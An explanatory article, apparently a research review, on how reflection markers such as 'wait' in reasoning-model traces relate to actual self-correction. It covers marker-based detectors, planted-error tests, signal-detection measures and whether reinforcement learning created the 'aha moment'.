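The correct answer is 1,440, which is two orders for the subjects times 3! = 6 orders for the maths books times 5! = 120 orders for the English books. The model's figure also includes arrangements that split up the English books. The judge's second question is only whether the reflection affirms what came before, and here it does. But the check was not redundant, because the model had made a mistake and missed it.

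## How much revision happens without a marker?

By one estimate, about half of the revisions that OLMo-3 writes after zero-RL training begin without any listed marker, and a detector that looks only for an opening "wait" would miss more than three-quarters of all the revisions. The estimate is rough because it relies on a judge model's labels.

### Why misses are hard to count

A reader can measure a detector's precision by checking only the passages it flagged, but measuring recall also requires labeling the unflagged text, which is usually most of the trace and contains few revisions.

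In the invented example of 1,000 sentences, the detector flagged 80 and missed 20 cases of backtracking among the other 920. A reader could check all 80 in an afternoon, but a random sample of 100 from the other 920 would contain only about two of the missed cases. Finding two in 100 is compatible with a true rate of 0.6% to 7.0%, or 5 to 64 missed cases among the 920. Since 30 of the 80 flagged sentences were real cases, the detector's recall could be between 32% and 86%.

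Researchers can sample sentences with and without markers separately and then weight the results. *Inherited, Not Invented* did this for 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and a late zero-RL checkpoint. Based on the human panel's labels, an estimated 15.9% of sentences at the late checkpoint revise something, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 36.0%. A single label can move the estimate a long way if its sentence comes from a large group, because that sentence stands for many others.

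### Explicit and implicit reflection

Another approach is to plant the errors. Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, a study from the company Essential AI, gave models flawed solutions and let them continue. They distinguish two forms of reflection:

- Explicit reflection: the model writes something that recognises and addresses the mistake, whether or not its final answer is right.
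- Implicit reflection: the model reaches the right answer without pointing out the mistake.

This distinction is different from the one between marked and unmarked revision. In one of the study's examples, the prompt ended with "Wait," and the model continued "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." The model named the mistake without using a marker from the lists of Liu, Zhu or Yan and their colleagues, so the continuation is both explicit reflection and an unmarked revision. The table shows variants of this sentence for a trace in which the earlier answer was 7.

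| | With a listed marker | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Names the mistake | "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." | "We forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." |
| Does not name it | "Wait, so the answer is 8." | "So the answer is 8." |

A keyword detector separates the columns, while Shah and colleagues separate the rows.

### What the planted errors revealed

For GSM8K, the team built the flawed solutions in four steps:

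1. DeepSeek-V3 turned the reasoning in a correct solution into a Python program.
2. It introduced an error, such as a changed starting quantity, an altered calculation or a missing final step.
3. The team had the program converted back into prose and discarded any case where the answer had stayed the same.
4. They added "Wait," and asked the model under test to continue.

This produced 9,070 flawed solutions from 1,319 questions. Similar procedures covered code, logic and trivia. A second set of tests used the models' own wrong answers. It kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had failed, which left small sets of hard questions.

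Shah and colleagues tested 40 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2, an earlier open model family. DeepSeek-V3 also judged whether each output contained explicit reflection. The researchers counted a correct answer as implicit reflection if the judge found no explicit reflection.

The paper reports the split between the two forms mainly as trends over pretraining. For solutions with planted errors, the table gives the correlation between the logarithm of pretraining compute and the share of questions that the models answered correctly using each form.

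| Task | Correct with explicit reflection | Correct with implicit reflection |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version | 0.86 | −0.01 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| CruxEval, predicting a program's output | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| CruxEval, predicting its input | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.62 |

On GSM8K-Platinum, explicit reflection accounted for most of the improvement. But a correlation near zero doesn't mean that implicit reflection was rare, because a model that silently overcame a fifth of the errors throughout pretraining would also show no trend. TriviaQA is an exception because a model can often answer its questions from memory, without working through the flawed reasoning.

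The method probably overcounts implicit reflection. Measured against human labels, the judge had at least 95% precision on all three benchmarks the team checked, but its recall was between 61% and 76%. Suppose 70 of 100 correct GSM8K answers contain explicit reflection. At the measured recall of 71% and precision of 95%, the judge would flag about 52 answers. The other 48 would count as implicit, although only 30 lack explicit reflection. Some of those 30 might involve no reflection at all, since a model can ignore the flawed solution and start afresh.

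The prompt also affects the split. "Wait," invites a model to look for a mistake, so Shah and colleagues compared it with no added words (A) and with "Wait, I made a mistake" (B). They found that accuracy with "Wait," roughly followed

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e \times \text{acc}_B + (1 - e) \times \text{acc}_A$$

where $e$ is the share of outputs with explicit reflection after "Wait,", $\text{acc}_B$ is the accuracy with prompt B, and $\text{acc}_A$ is the accuracy from implicit reflection with no added words. With invented values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, accuracy would be 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36, and a third of the correct answers would come without a stated correction. Ordinary traces have no such prompt before each mistake, so silent corrections may be more common in them than in these tests.

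### Revisions that open without a marker

*Inherited, Not Invented* estimates the share of revisions in ordinary traces that have a marker. It defines a revision as a sentence that changes an earlier value, negates an earlier statement or restarts a derivation. The researchers identified revisions with a rule and a judge model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They removed any opening marker before passing a sentence to the judge, so a "wait" at the start could not influence the label.

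They then calculated what share of these revisions opened with a listed marker. Their broad list includes "wait", "hold on", "hmm", "actually", "but", "however", "alternatively", "oh" and "no", and phrases such as "let me check" and "I made a mistake".

The paper gives two figures for what appears to be the same measure, the share of revisions that open with a marker at the last checkpoint of OLMo-3's zero-RL training. A table of predictions and results gives 46.1%, the text about the same prediction gives 51.8%, and the paper does not explain the difference. By either figure, about half of the revisions open without a marker, and the share that open with one is below the 60% that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for calling markers nearly obligatory.

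"Wait" made up 45.6% of the marked openings. Multiplying this by the two published shares suggests that "wait" opens only 21% to 24% of all revisions. Searching for "wait" anywhere in the sentence would find somewhat more revisions, including those that open with "But wait".

The share varies widely between models:

| Model | Judged revisions that open with a listed marker |
|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 62.6% ± 3.8 |
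| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 56.0% ± 5.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 20.5% ± 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 13.0% ± 7.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 7.5% ± 2.0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 6.1% ± 3.6 |

QwQ-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B are both based on Qwen2.5-32B. If each made 100 revisions, a detector that looked for these openings would find about 63 in QwQ-32B's traces and 8 in Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's. QwQ-32B would then appear to revise about eight times as often.

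All of these figures depend on the judge, and the researchers treat them as exploratory. The judge agreed with the human panel at κ = 0.64 on the 60 sentences from OLMo-3, but at only 0.19 on an earlier set of 59. When it mislabels ordinary sentences as revisions, it can lower the marked share, because most ordinary sentences open without a marker. Suppose it labels 100 sentences as revisions and 48 open with a marker. If 20 of the other 52 are not really revisions, the true share is 48 of 80, or 60%. The error is likely to be largest for models that seldom revise, since false labels then make up more of the total. This could partly explain the low figures for Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO.

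### Words that a "wait" list misses

NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1 traces, hardly ever writes "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* reports that it opens sentences with "but" at a rate of 98.3 per thousand and "perhaps" at 28.1, compared with 0.2 for "wait". The paper doesn't give the unit for these rates, but if it is tokens, as in most of the paper, nearly one token in ten is a "but" at the start of a sentence. These counts don't show how many of the sentences revise anything, but a detector that searches only for "wait" would miss almost all of those that do.

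The same study trained three models from Qwen2.5-Math with zero-RL. Of the sentences these models began with a word from the study's broad list, at least 99.6% began with "however". None of the five published lists compared earlier includes "however".

A model may also learn to correct itself without a conversational tone. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 logic puzzles with rule-based rewards. They report that it developed reflection and verification, which were absent from the puzzle data. Yang and colleagues cite this replication as an example of self-correction without the "Wait, wait" tone. A stricter list of markers could still find some of these corrections, because a phrase such as "recheck" can appear without that tone.

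Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tried to keep two small DeepSeek models from using 35 listed markers, including "wait", "alternatively", "perhaps" and "I". In one version they asked the models to avoid these words, and in another they set the probability of writing them to zero. They report that the models could still verify and revise their work. A detector using the same list would have missed every revision in the second version.

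This shows that the models can revise without the words, but not how often they do so when the words are available. When "wait" is blocked, a model may use other words for a correction that it would normally have marked.

### Code, agents and other languages

The CruxEval tests provide some evidence from code. In one, a partly trained OLMo-2 model had to find an input that would make a short Python function return a given string. The function reversed two words, but the model's first answer had them in the same order as the output. After the added "Wait,", the model wrote "I think I got it wrong" and swapped them. The model's own words contain no marker from the lists of Liu, Zhu or Yan and their colleagues.

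Models can also check their work by running code. On the binomial problem from Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reaches its answer, writes "Let's confirm this with Python code", and gets the same value. The three lists would miss this check too. An agent could also correct a failed command by rerunning it with a different argument, without writing anything about the mistake. A detector would have to compare the two commands and their results to find that revision.

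An English word list also misses corrections written in Chinese. This matters even for English problems, because R1-Zero mixes languages in its traces, as *Inherited, Not Invented* notes. The study lists other languages among the cases it did not test.

### A silent correction

In this constructed trace, a value changes between two steps without comment:

1. Eight boxes of 24 tiles hold 182 tiles.
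2. The floor needs 150 tiles.
3. That leaves 192 − 150 = 42 tiles.

The first step is wrong, because 8 × 24 = 192. The third step uses the correct value with no mention of the mistake. No word list could catch this correction without also flagging ordinary arithmetic, and a pipeline that sends a judge model only text with a keyword would leave it out.

To catch the correction, a detector would have to record that 182 is the number of tiles in eight boxes and match 192 to the same quantity, although step 3 does not name it. It would then have to rule out that the quantity itself had changed, as it would have if step 3 were "Ten tiles are broken, which leaves 172". The detector would also have to recompute 8 × 24 to check that the new value is right, since "172 − 150 = 22" would replace one wrong value with another.

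*Inherited, Not Invented* tried a simpler value-change detector, which flagged a continuation if it restated the previous step's quantity with a different value. The detector needed an equation that a program could extract, which alone excluded 172 of 300 starting passages. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checked 50 of the detector's matches and confirmed only five. The detector also missed all 19 judge-labelled revisions in which Qwen3-32B found a changed value. The researchers rejected the measure as invalid, although with only 19 cases its true recall could be as high as 17%.

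Planted errors make unmarked revision easier to detect, because the researcher knows the wrong value, the right one and where the change should happen. A program could then check whether the model continues with 182 or 192. In an ordinary trace, the program would first have to find the mistake.

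## Does a marker mean the same thing in every model and at every stage of training?

How much a "wait" indicates about the step before it depends on the model and its stage of training. Spelling, prompt and sampling temperature also change how many markers a detector finds with the same word list.

### Vocabulary by family

In Liu and colleagues' study, base models from different families tended to use different reflective phrases. Seven of the 15 terms on the list, including "double-check" and "recheck", were most common in Qwen2.5 models.

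*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), a paper on training models to check themselves less, argues that one fixed list of reflection words is enough. The paper takes its list from the output of two small DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and compares it with the most frequent reflection words in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPT-OSS-20B and the finance model Fin-R1-7B. Six words are among the most frequent in all three: "wait", "maybe", "check", "but", "hmm" and "alternative".

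The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues studied base models, whereas these three models had already learned to write long reasoning traces. Models that share a vocabulary can still use it at different rates. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports 4.4 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens for QwQ-32B and at most 0.8 for gpt-oss-120b.

A single model's wording can also change with the problem. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether models correct errors planted in their own output, and lists the most common first word for reasoning models on each of three datasets. QwQ-32B most often began with "Wait," on all three, in 38% to 77% of cases. Qwen3-14B always began with "In" on the first dataset, but its most common first word was "Wait," on the second (38%) and "Therefore," on the third (22%). A detector that checked only the first word would detect no reflection by Qwen3-14B on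 the first dataset, even if the model later corrected the error.

### Markers in correct and incorrect answers

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B:

- R1-32B (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B), which learned from about 800,000 examples.
- s1.1-32B, which learned from only about 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces.
- QwQ-32B, whose developers used a larger but undisclosed amount of data.

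The researchers took 230 questions from two mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. At each blank line in a trace, they recorded the model's probability for each possible next word, then averaged these probabilities over correct and incorrect traces.

| Model | "Wait": correct | "Wait": incorrect | "Alternatively": correct | "Alternatively": incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 15.4% | 25.8% | 3.7% | 9.0% |
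| s1.1-32B | 8.2% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 18.4% |
| QwQ-32B | not listed | not listed | 7.8% | 17.8% |

"Alternatively" is about twice as probable in incorrect traces as in correct ones for all three models. "Wait" is less consistent. Its probability differs greatly between correct and incorrect traces in R1-32B but only slightly in s1.1-32B, and Hwang and colleagues don't list it among the words that distinguish the two in QwQ-32B. "The" is associated with correct answers in R1-32B but with incorrect ones in QwQ-32B.

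A model's size seems to affect what a marker means less than its training does. In the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the DeepSeek model, "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But" were more probable in incorrect traces than in correct ones.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that models use these words to revise faulty reasoning. But the questions range from routine exercises to AIME problems, so difficulty could again explain both the markers and the errors. The averages describe whole traces, so they don't show whether a particular "wait" follows a particular mistake.

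A second analysis examined what the small training set had taught. The researchers cut each trace at successive points, prompted the model for an answer at each one, and tracked the probability of the correct answer. In successful traces, this probability tended to jump. They called a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and a "wait" after it a "recall". These labels depend only on position, so "Wait, that's interesting" counts as a rethink if it comes before the jump.

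Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many "wait"s as R1-32B. But a rethink in R1-32B was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. The larger number of "wait"s in s1.1-32B explains only part of this difference. If each trace had one large jump and one "wait" just before it, writing 1.5 times as many "wait"s would lower the share that precede a jump by a third, but the observed share was about three-quarters lower. Training on a thousand examples seems to have taught s1.1-32B to write "wait" but not to use it as R1-32B does.

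### A test with planted errors

Shah and colleagues planted errors to study reflection. *Inherited, Not Invented* plants them to measure what a marker signals about the step before it:

1. The researchers prepare the opening steps of a correct solution, for example ending with "8 × 24 = 192".
2. They make a copy with one arithmetic error, such as "8 × 24 = 182".
3. The model continues both versions.
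4. A program records whether a marker appears within two sentences.

The hit rate is the share of faulty openings that are followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for sound openings. No judge model is used, so judge errors cannot affect the result.

Two figures from signal detection theory summarise these rates, sensitivity ($d'$) and criterion ($c$):

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

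$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve, so $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. The theory assumes that each step produces some evidence of an error, and that the marker appears when this evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence from faulty steps and the average from sound steps. It is 0 if the marker is equally common after both. The criterion gives the position of the threshold. A positive value means the marker appears sparingly, so misses are more common than false alarms, and a negative value means the reverse.

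For "wait" in the OLMo-3 base model, the hit rate was 47.1% and the false-alarm rate 19.9%. The corresponding $z$ values are −0.073 and −0.845, which give

$$d' = -0.073 + 0.845 \approx 0.77, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.073 - 0.845) \approx 0.46$$

| "Wait" in OLMo-3 7B | Base model | After RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
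| Criterion, $c$ | 0.46 | 0.01 |

After RL-Zero, the developers' name for their zero-RL training, "wait" distinguished faulty steps from sound ones better and appeared more often after both. At the start of training, it failed to appear after 52.9% of the faulty steps (misses) and appeared after 19.9% of the sound ones (false alarms). By the end, the two rates were almost equal, at 26.3% and 25.4%, which is why the criterion is close to zero.

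Reinforcement learning rewards a whole response, so the researchers expected "wait" to spread to places without errors and lose its connection with mistakes. This prediction failed because, although false alarms increased, hits increased more.

### How much evidence is one "wait"?

The share of "wait"s that follow an error depends partly on how common errors are, so a hit rate of 73.7% does not mean that 73.7% of "wait"s follow an error. Suppose that out of 1,000 steps, 50 contain an error and 950 are sound, and that the model responds to its own errors as it does to planted ones.

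| | Base model | After RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps followed by "wait" | 24 | 37 |
| Sound steps followed by "wait" | 189 | 241 |
| Chance of an error, given "wait" | 11% | 13% |
| Chance of an error, given no "wait" | 3.4% | 1.8% |

A "wait" raises the probability that the preceding step was wrong from 5% to 11% in the base model and to 13% after training. In both cases, most "wait"s follow a correct step. A step without a "wait" is about half as likely to be wrong after training as before, so the absence of the word also becomes more informative.

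But training also makes errors less common. OLMo-3's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 52% to 85%. If the share of faulty steps halved to 2.5%, a "wait" after training would imply only a 7% chance of an error, down from 11% at the start, even though the marker would be better at picking out mistakes.

These percentages matter for methods that treat "wait" as a sign that something has gone wrong, including some that estimate a model's uncertainty. They are not the marker's precision in detecting reflection. A method tuned on one checkpoint could misjudge the next.

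The planted errors were all arithmetic slips, and a misread question or a false assumption might produce different rates. The hit rate also depends on both how often the model detects the error and how often it then writes "wait". If a model replaced 182 with 192 without writing "wait", that would count as a miss. A higher hit rate could therefore come from better error detection, more frequent use of "wait" after detection, or both.

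The test captures only part of the increase in "wait". Whatever the share of faulty steps, the share of steps with a "wait" soon after them could have grown by at most 56%, the increase in the hit rate. Over the same training, the number of "wait"s per 1,000 tokens rose by about 150%, from 4.9 to 12.4. The test records only whether a marker appears within two sentences of a step, so it doesn't count repeats such as "Wait, wait" or a "wait" that comes later. Sentences that open with "wait" also shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1, which leaves room for more of them in the same amount of text.

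### When reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning

OLMo-3's developers also trained "Think" versions, which went through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces and then preference tuning (training on comparisons between responses) before reinforcement learning. For these models, *Inherited, Not Invented* reports $d'$ and $c$ only for its broad list, with any marker on the list counting. The RL-Zero figures in the next table use the same list, so they differ from those for "wait" alone. The hit and false-alarm rates are calculated from $d'$ and $c$.

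| Any marker, before → after RL | $d'$ | $c$ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero, 7B | 0.57 → 1.09 | 0.11 → −0.24 | 57% → 78% | 35% → 38% |
| Think, 7B | 0.82 → 1.02 | −0.14 → −0.19 | 71% → 76% | 39% → 37% |
| Think, 32B | 0.97 → 0.86 | −0.20 → −0.05 | 75% → 68% | 39% → 35% |

Reinforcement learning changed the marker much less in the Think models. The 7B model's sensitivity rose modestly, and the 32B model's fell by an amount that sampling error could explain. The researchers had predicted that markers would appear more readily in the 32B model too, but its criterion became stricter.

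The 7B Think model descends from the same base as the RL-Zero model, but its sensitivity was already 0.82 when reinforcement learning began. Its earlier fine-tuning may have produced part of the sensitivity that the other model gained through RL-Zero. However, each series uses its own prompt template, so differences between the rows are less reliable than changes within them. Each row also describes a single training run, and another run of the same recipe could give different results.

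The contexts in which the models wrote "wait" followed a similar pattern. The researchers grouped uses of the word by context and compared their distribution across the groups before and after training, with a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The difference was 0.05 for RL-Zero, against a background noise level of 0.002, measured between two halves of the base model's output. For the 7B Think model, the difference stayed at the noise level.

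### A lost comma

During RL-Zero training, the share of "wait" uses written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. The model increasingly wrote "Wait no" or "Wait let me" instead. Most of the change came between steps 1,000 and 1,900, not gradually over the whole run.

A detector that searches for the bare word, as Zhu and colleagues' does, is unaffected. One that requires the comma would report a different history. Multiplying each model's rate by its comma share gives what such a detector would find:

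| Per 1,000 tokens, before → after RL | "Wait" in any spelling | "Wait," only |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero, 7B | 4.9 → 12.4 | 4.4 → 4.7 |
| Think, 7B | 3.9 → 4.5 | 2.1 → 3.5 |

The comma rule would hide nearly all of the increase in the RL-Zero model. In the Think model, where the comma share rose from 55.0% to 78.2%, it would make a 17% increase look like one of about 66%. Someone using the rule to compare the two runs would conclude that reinforcement learning had affected the Think model more.

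Earlier stages of the Think model's training also changed the spelling. The comma share fell from 91.7% at the end of supervised fine-tuning to 55.0% at the start of reinforcement learning, which suggests that the preference tuning in between removed many of the commas.

Comparisons between models also depend on which form is counted. QwQ-32B uses the comma form 89.3% of the time and gpt-oss-120b between 0% and 9.9%, depending on its reasoning-effort setting. QwQ-32B uses the bare word about five times as often as gpt-oss-120b does at high effort, but the comma form about 50 times as often.

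Other strict rules fail in similar ways. A case-sensitive search for "Wait" misses the second word of "Wait, wait", which the researcher may or may not want to count. A search for one token ID misses variants, because a model's vocabulary can have different tokens for "Wait" and "wait", and more for the same words with a leading space. Hwang and colleagues merged four such forms before computing probabilities. *Inherited, Not Invented* searches the decoded text instead of token IDs.

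A rule that accepts "wait" only at the start of a sentence would have worked well during RL-Zero training, because the share of "wait"s in that position barely changed, from 89.6% to 89.4%. Rules based on blank lines are more fragile. In correct traces from R1-32B, Hwang and colleagues found that the average probability of "Wait" was 15.4% after a blank line, 2.15% after a full stop and 0.03% over all positions. If one model separates its steps with blank lines and another uses single line breaks, a blank-line rule won't give comparable figures for the two.

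### Temperature and prompt

Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 greatly increased the trained model's use of "wait" but hardly changed the base model's. The apparent effect of training therefore depends on the setting:

| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Base model | After RL-Zero | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 2.5-fold |
| Temperature 0.6 | 5.1 | 76.5 | 15-fold |

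Loops probably explain much of the difference. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that open reasoning models commonly looped at low temperatures, though larger models looped less. Models fine-tuned on another model's traces looped often, even when the original model rarely did. Raising the temperature reduced looping, but the responses remained longer than necessary.

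Loops distort results most when a rule counts every match. They have little effect when a rule labels whole responses, because one "wait" is enough to make a response positive. Discarding unfinished responses at a temperature of 0.6 would remove 29.1% of the trained model's responses but only 17.8% of the base model's, so the remaining samples might contain different mixes of problems.

Low temperature doesn't distort every comparison. At step 400 of RL-Zero, the rate was 1.58 times the base model's at a temperature of 1.0, and 1.55 times when the model always chose its most probable next token.

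The prompt can matter even more. On GSM8K, the OLMo-3 base model wrote 4.62 "wait"s per 1,000 tokens and the RL-Zero model wrote 17.10. On science questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with five worked examples in the prompt, their rates were 0.03 and 0.22. The questions alone can't explain these low rates, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 4.10 on the same questions with the same kind of prompt. The OLMo-3 models may have imitated the style of the worked examples. A detector run only on the MMLU-Pro responses would find almost no "wait"s from the RL-Zero model, which writes one about every 60 tokens on GSM8K.

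## Do rising "aha moment" counts show that reinforcement learning taught reflection?

By itself, a rising count shows only that a model writes certain words more often than it did earlier in training. Several base models could already reflect before any reinforcement learning, and models usually learn to write "wait" from their training data. Reinforcement learning can still make the word more common, and there is some evidence that it makes reflection more common too.

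### The case that it did

DeepSeek had good reasons for its claim. It did not prompt R1-Zero to reflect or reward it for reflecting, and it gave the model no worked solutions during this training. If reflective words still became five to seven times as frequent, the training must have caused the increase. Accuracy rose over the same run, so it was natural to connect that improvement with the rise in reflective words.

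Two projects that applied zero-RL to Qwen2.5 base models also counted reflective expressions and described reflection as emerging during training.

| Source | Starting model | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Total uses of ten words: wait, mistake, however, but, retry, error, verify, wrong, evaluate, check |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 base models | Matches for five case-sensitive text patterns |
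| *SRPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | Responses with at least one listed expression, including "but" and "maybe" |

The details for DeepSeek and Open-Reasoner-Zero come from *Inherited, Not Invented*, which repeated both counts on other models. It notes that DeepSeek did not adjust its totals for length. Two of DeepSeek's ten words, "but" and "however", are ordinary connectives, and "check" or "error" can appear in any solution to a programming problem.

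*SRPO*, from the Kwaipilot team, compares the effects of training the same base model on different kinds of problem. The model trained only on mathematics wrote longer responses in which it checked and re-examined its steps, and it kept working step by step when it moved to coding tasks. The model trained only on code wrote short responses, often with hardly any reasoning before the solution. Since the base model was the same, the difference must come from the reinforcement learning. The evidence for this difference is thin, though, consisting of response lengths and a few printed examples.

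### Four claims in one

"Reinforcement learning taught reflection" can mean at least four things:

- Reinforcement learning created the word. The model hardly ever wrote "wait" before training and writes it regularly afterwards.
- Reinforcement learning made the word more frequent. The model already wrote "wait" and now writes it more.
- Reinforcement learning created the behaviour. The model did not examine its earlier steps before training, and now it does.
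- Reinforcement learning made the behaviour more useful. Reflection now repairs more mistakes than it used to, or introduces fewer.

A curve of word counts directly shows only how often a model uses a word. It can show that training introduced the word only if it starts from the base model, with a count near zero. Finding out whether the model is reflecting requires reading its traces or running tests with planted errors, and finding out whether the reflection is useful requires checking the answers.

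Reinforcement learning cannot create a word in the strictest sense, because it only strengthens or weakens what the model happens to write. But even a rare word can appear many times in a long training run. DeepSeek sampled 512 responses at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all. If only one response in 10,000 contained "wait", and that rate never rose, the word would still appear in more than 500 responses. Each time it appeared in a successful response, training would make it slightly more likely. Saying that training "created" a word therefore has to mean that the word went from very rare to common.

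### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Within weeks of DeepSeek's report, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, looked for reflection in models without reinforcement learning. They gave 500 questions from the MATH training set to base models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama families, sampled responses at a range of temperatures, and had people check the phrases that suggested reflection. As in their later paper, they left out "wait".

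The Qwen2.5 models showed the most reflection, with phrases such as "recheck", "rethink" and "let's correct it". DeepSeek-Math-7B wrote "let's think again". Reflection appeared on more questions at higher temperatures. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with no RL training, also corrected itself on a question that SimpleRL-Zero, an open zero-RL project, had used to illustrate the aha moment.

The pilot study found no reflective phrases in Llama-3.1-8B. The same team's later paper repeated the test with a fixed word list and found that Llama models often wrote "think again". A different word list may therefore overturn a finding that a base model never reflects.

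The pilot did not test DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that mattered most. Liu and colleagues tested it in a later paper, hosting the model themselves and using DeepSeek's own prompt. This was a better test than the Qwen2.5 models could provide, because those models readily answer questions without a prompt template. That made the team suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining included questions joined to answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least inclined to answer without a template, so the team considered it close to a pure text-continuation model. It still produced what the paper calls "a decent amount" of self-reflection.

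When both models answered the same questions, R1-Zero showed reflection on more of them than its base model did. This fits DeepSeek's view that training increased reflection, but R1-Zero's responses were also much longer, and counting by question favours longer responses because they have more chances to include reflection.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. Liu and colleagues cite the paper as suggesting that open replications of R1-Zero may have had no aha moment, because their base models already used reflective keywords. *Inherited, Not Invented* cites it as finding that base models can correct errors. Shah and colleagues also found reflection during pretraining when they tested models with planted errors.

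Together these results count strongly against the claim that reinforcement learning created reflection in the models tested. A defender of DeepSeek could reply that a base model trained on enormous amounts of text will occasionally produce almost anything, so a few reflective passages among thousands of responses do not amount to a skill. That is a fair reply, but it changes the claim to one that training made an occasional behaviour dependable. To show that, researchers would need to measure how reliably the model reflects when it has made a mistake.

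### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* examines the same question for the word "wait". It compares models on MATH-500 problems before and after training, including 18 zero-RL runs whose base models wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. The word stayed below that rate in 17 of the 18 runs, while median accuracy rose by 42.9 points.

In the most striking case, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, but the model wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. The word therefore contributed little to the rise in that project's own count of reflective patterns. The same is probably true of *SRPO*, which also started from Qwen2.5-32B. The study did not test *SRPO*'s model, but three other zero-RL models from the same base each wrote "wait" fewer than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens. The increase in "aha responses" may come more from "but" and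 "maybe".

Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy before training was 10.8%, 35.8% or 50.4%, depending on the prompt and settings, so part of the 80-point gain came from learning to answer in the expected way. But even starting from 50.4%, another project's training raised accuracy by 33 points without the word.

Nearly all the models that did write "wait" had another possible source for it:

| How the model was trained | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
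|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL, from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Base model not released | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

The paper's main text sets the threshold for adopting "wait" at 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens for the fine-tuned models, ten times its threshold for the zero-RL models. None of the 18 zero-RL runs would meet the higher threshold. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B was the only fine-tuned model that did not adopt "wait".

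OLMo-3 shows when the word arrived, because its developers released checkpoints from each stage:

| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| End of general pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| After mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| After RL-Zero | 12.68 | 84.9% |

The jump during mid-training probably came from the reasoning traces in the data. But the model also learned to solve the problems at that stage, so the timing alone does not distinguish learning the word from learning to reason. The researchers did not trace the word to particular training examples.

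Other models fit the pattern. MiMo-7B-Base and SmolLM3-3B-Base, whose pretraining included reasoning data, wrote "wait" more than four times per 1,000 tokens. OLMo-2's base model wrote it 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. The word disappeared when the developers fine-tuned the model on other data, and reinforcement learning did not bring it back.

### The exception, and the runs nobody tested

The exception among the 18 runs is General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Repeat measurements with three other random seeds gave lower rates, between 0.14 and 0.18, all well above the threshold.

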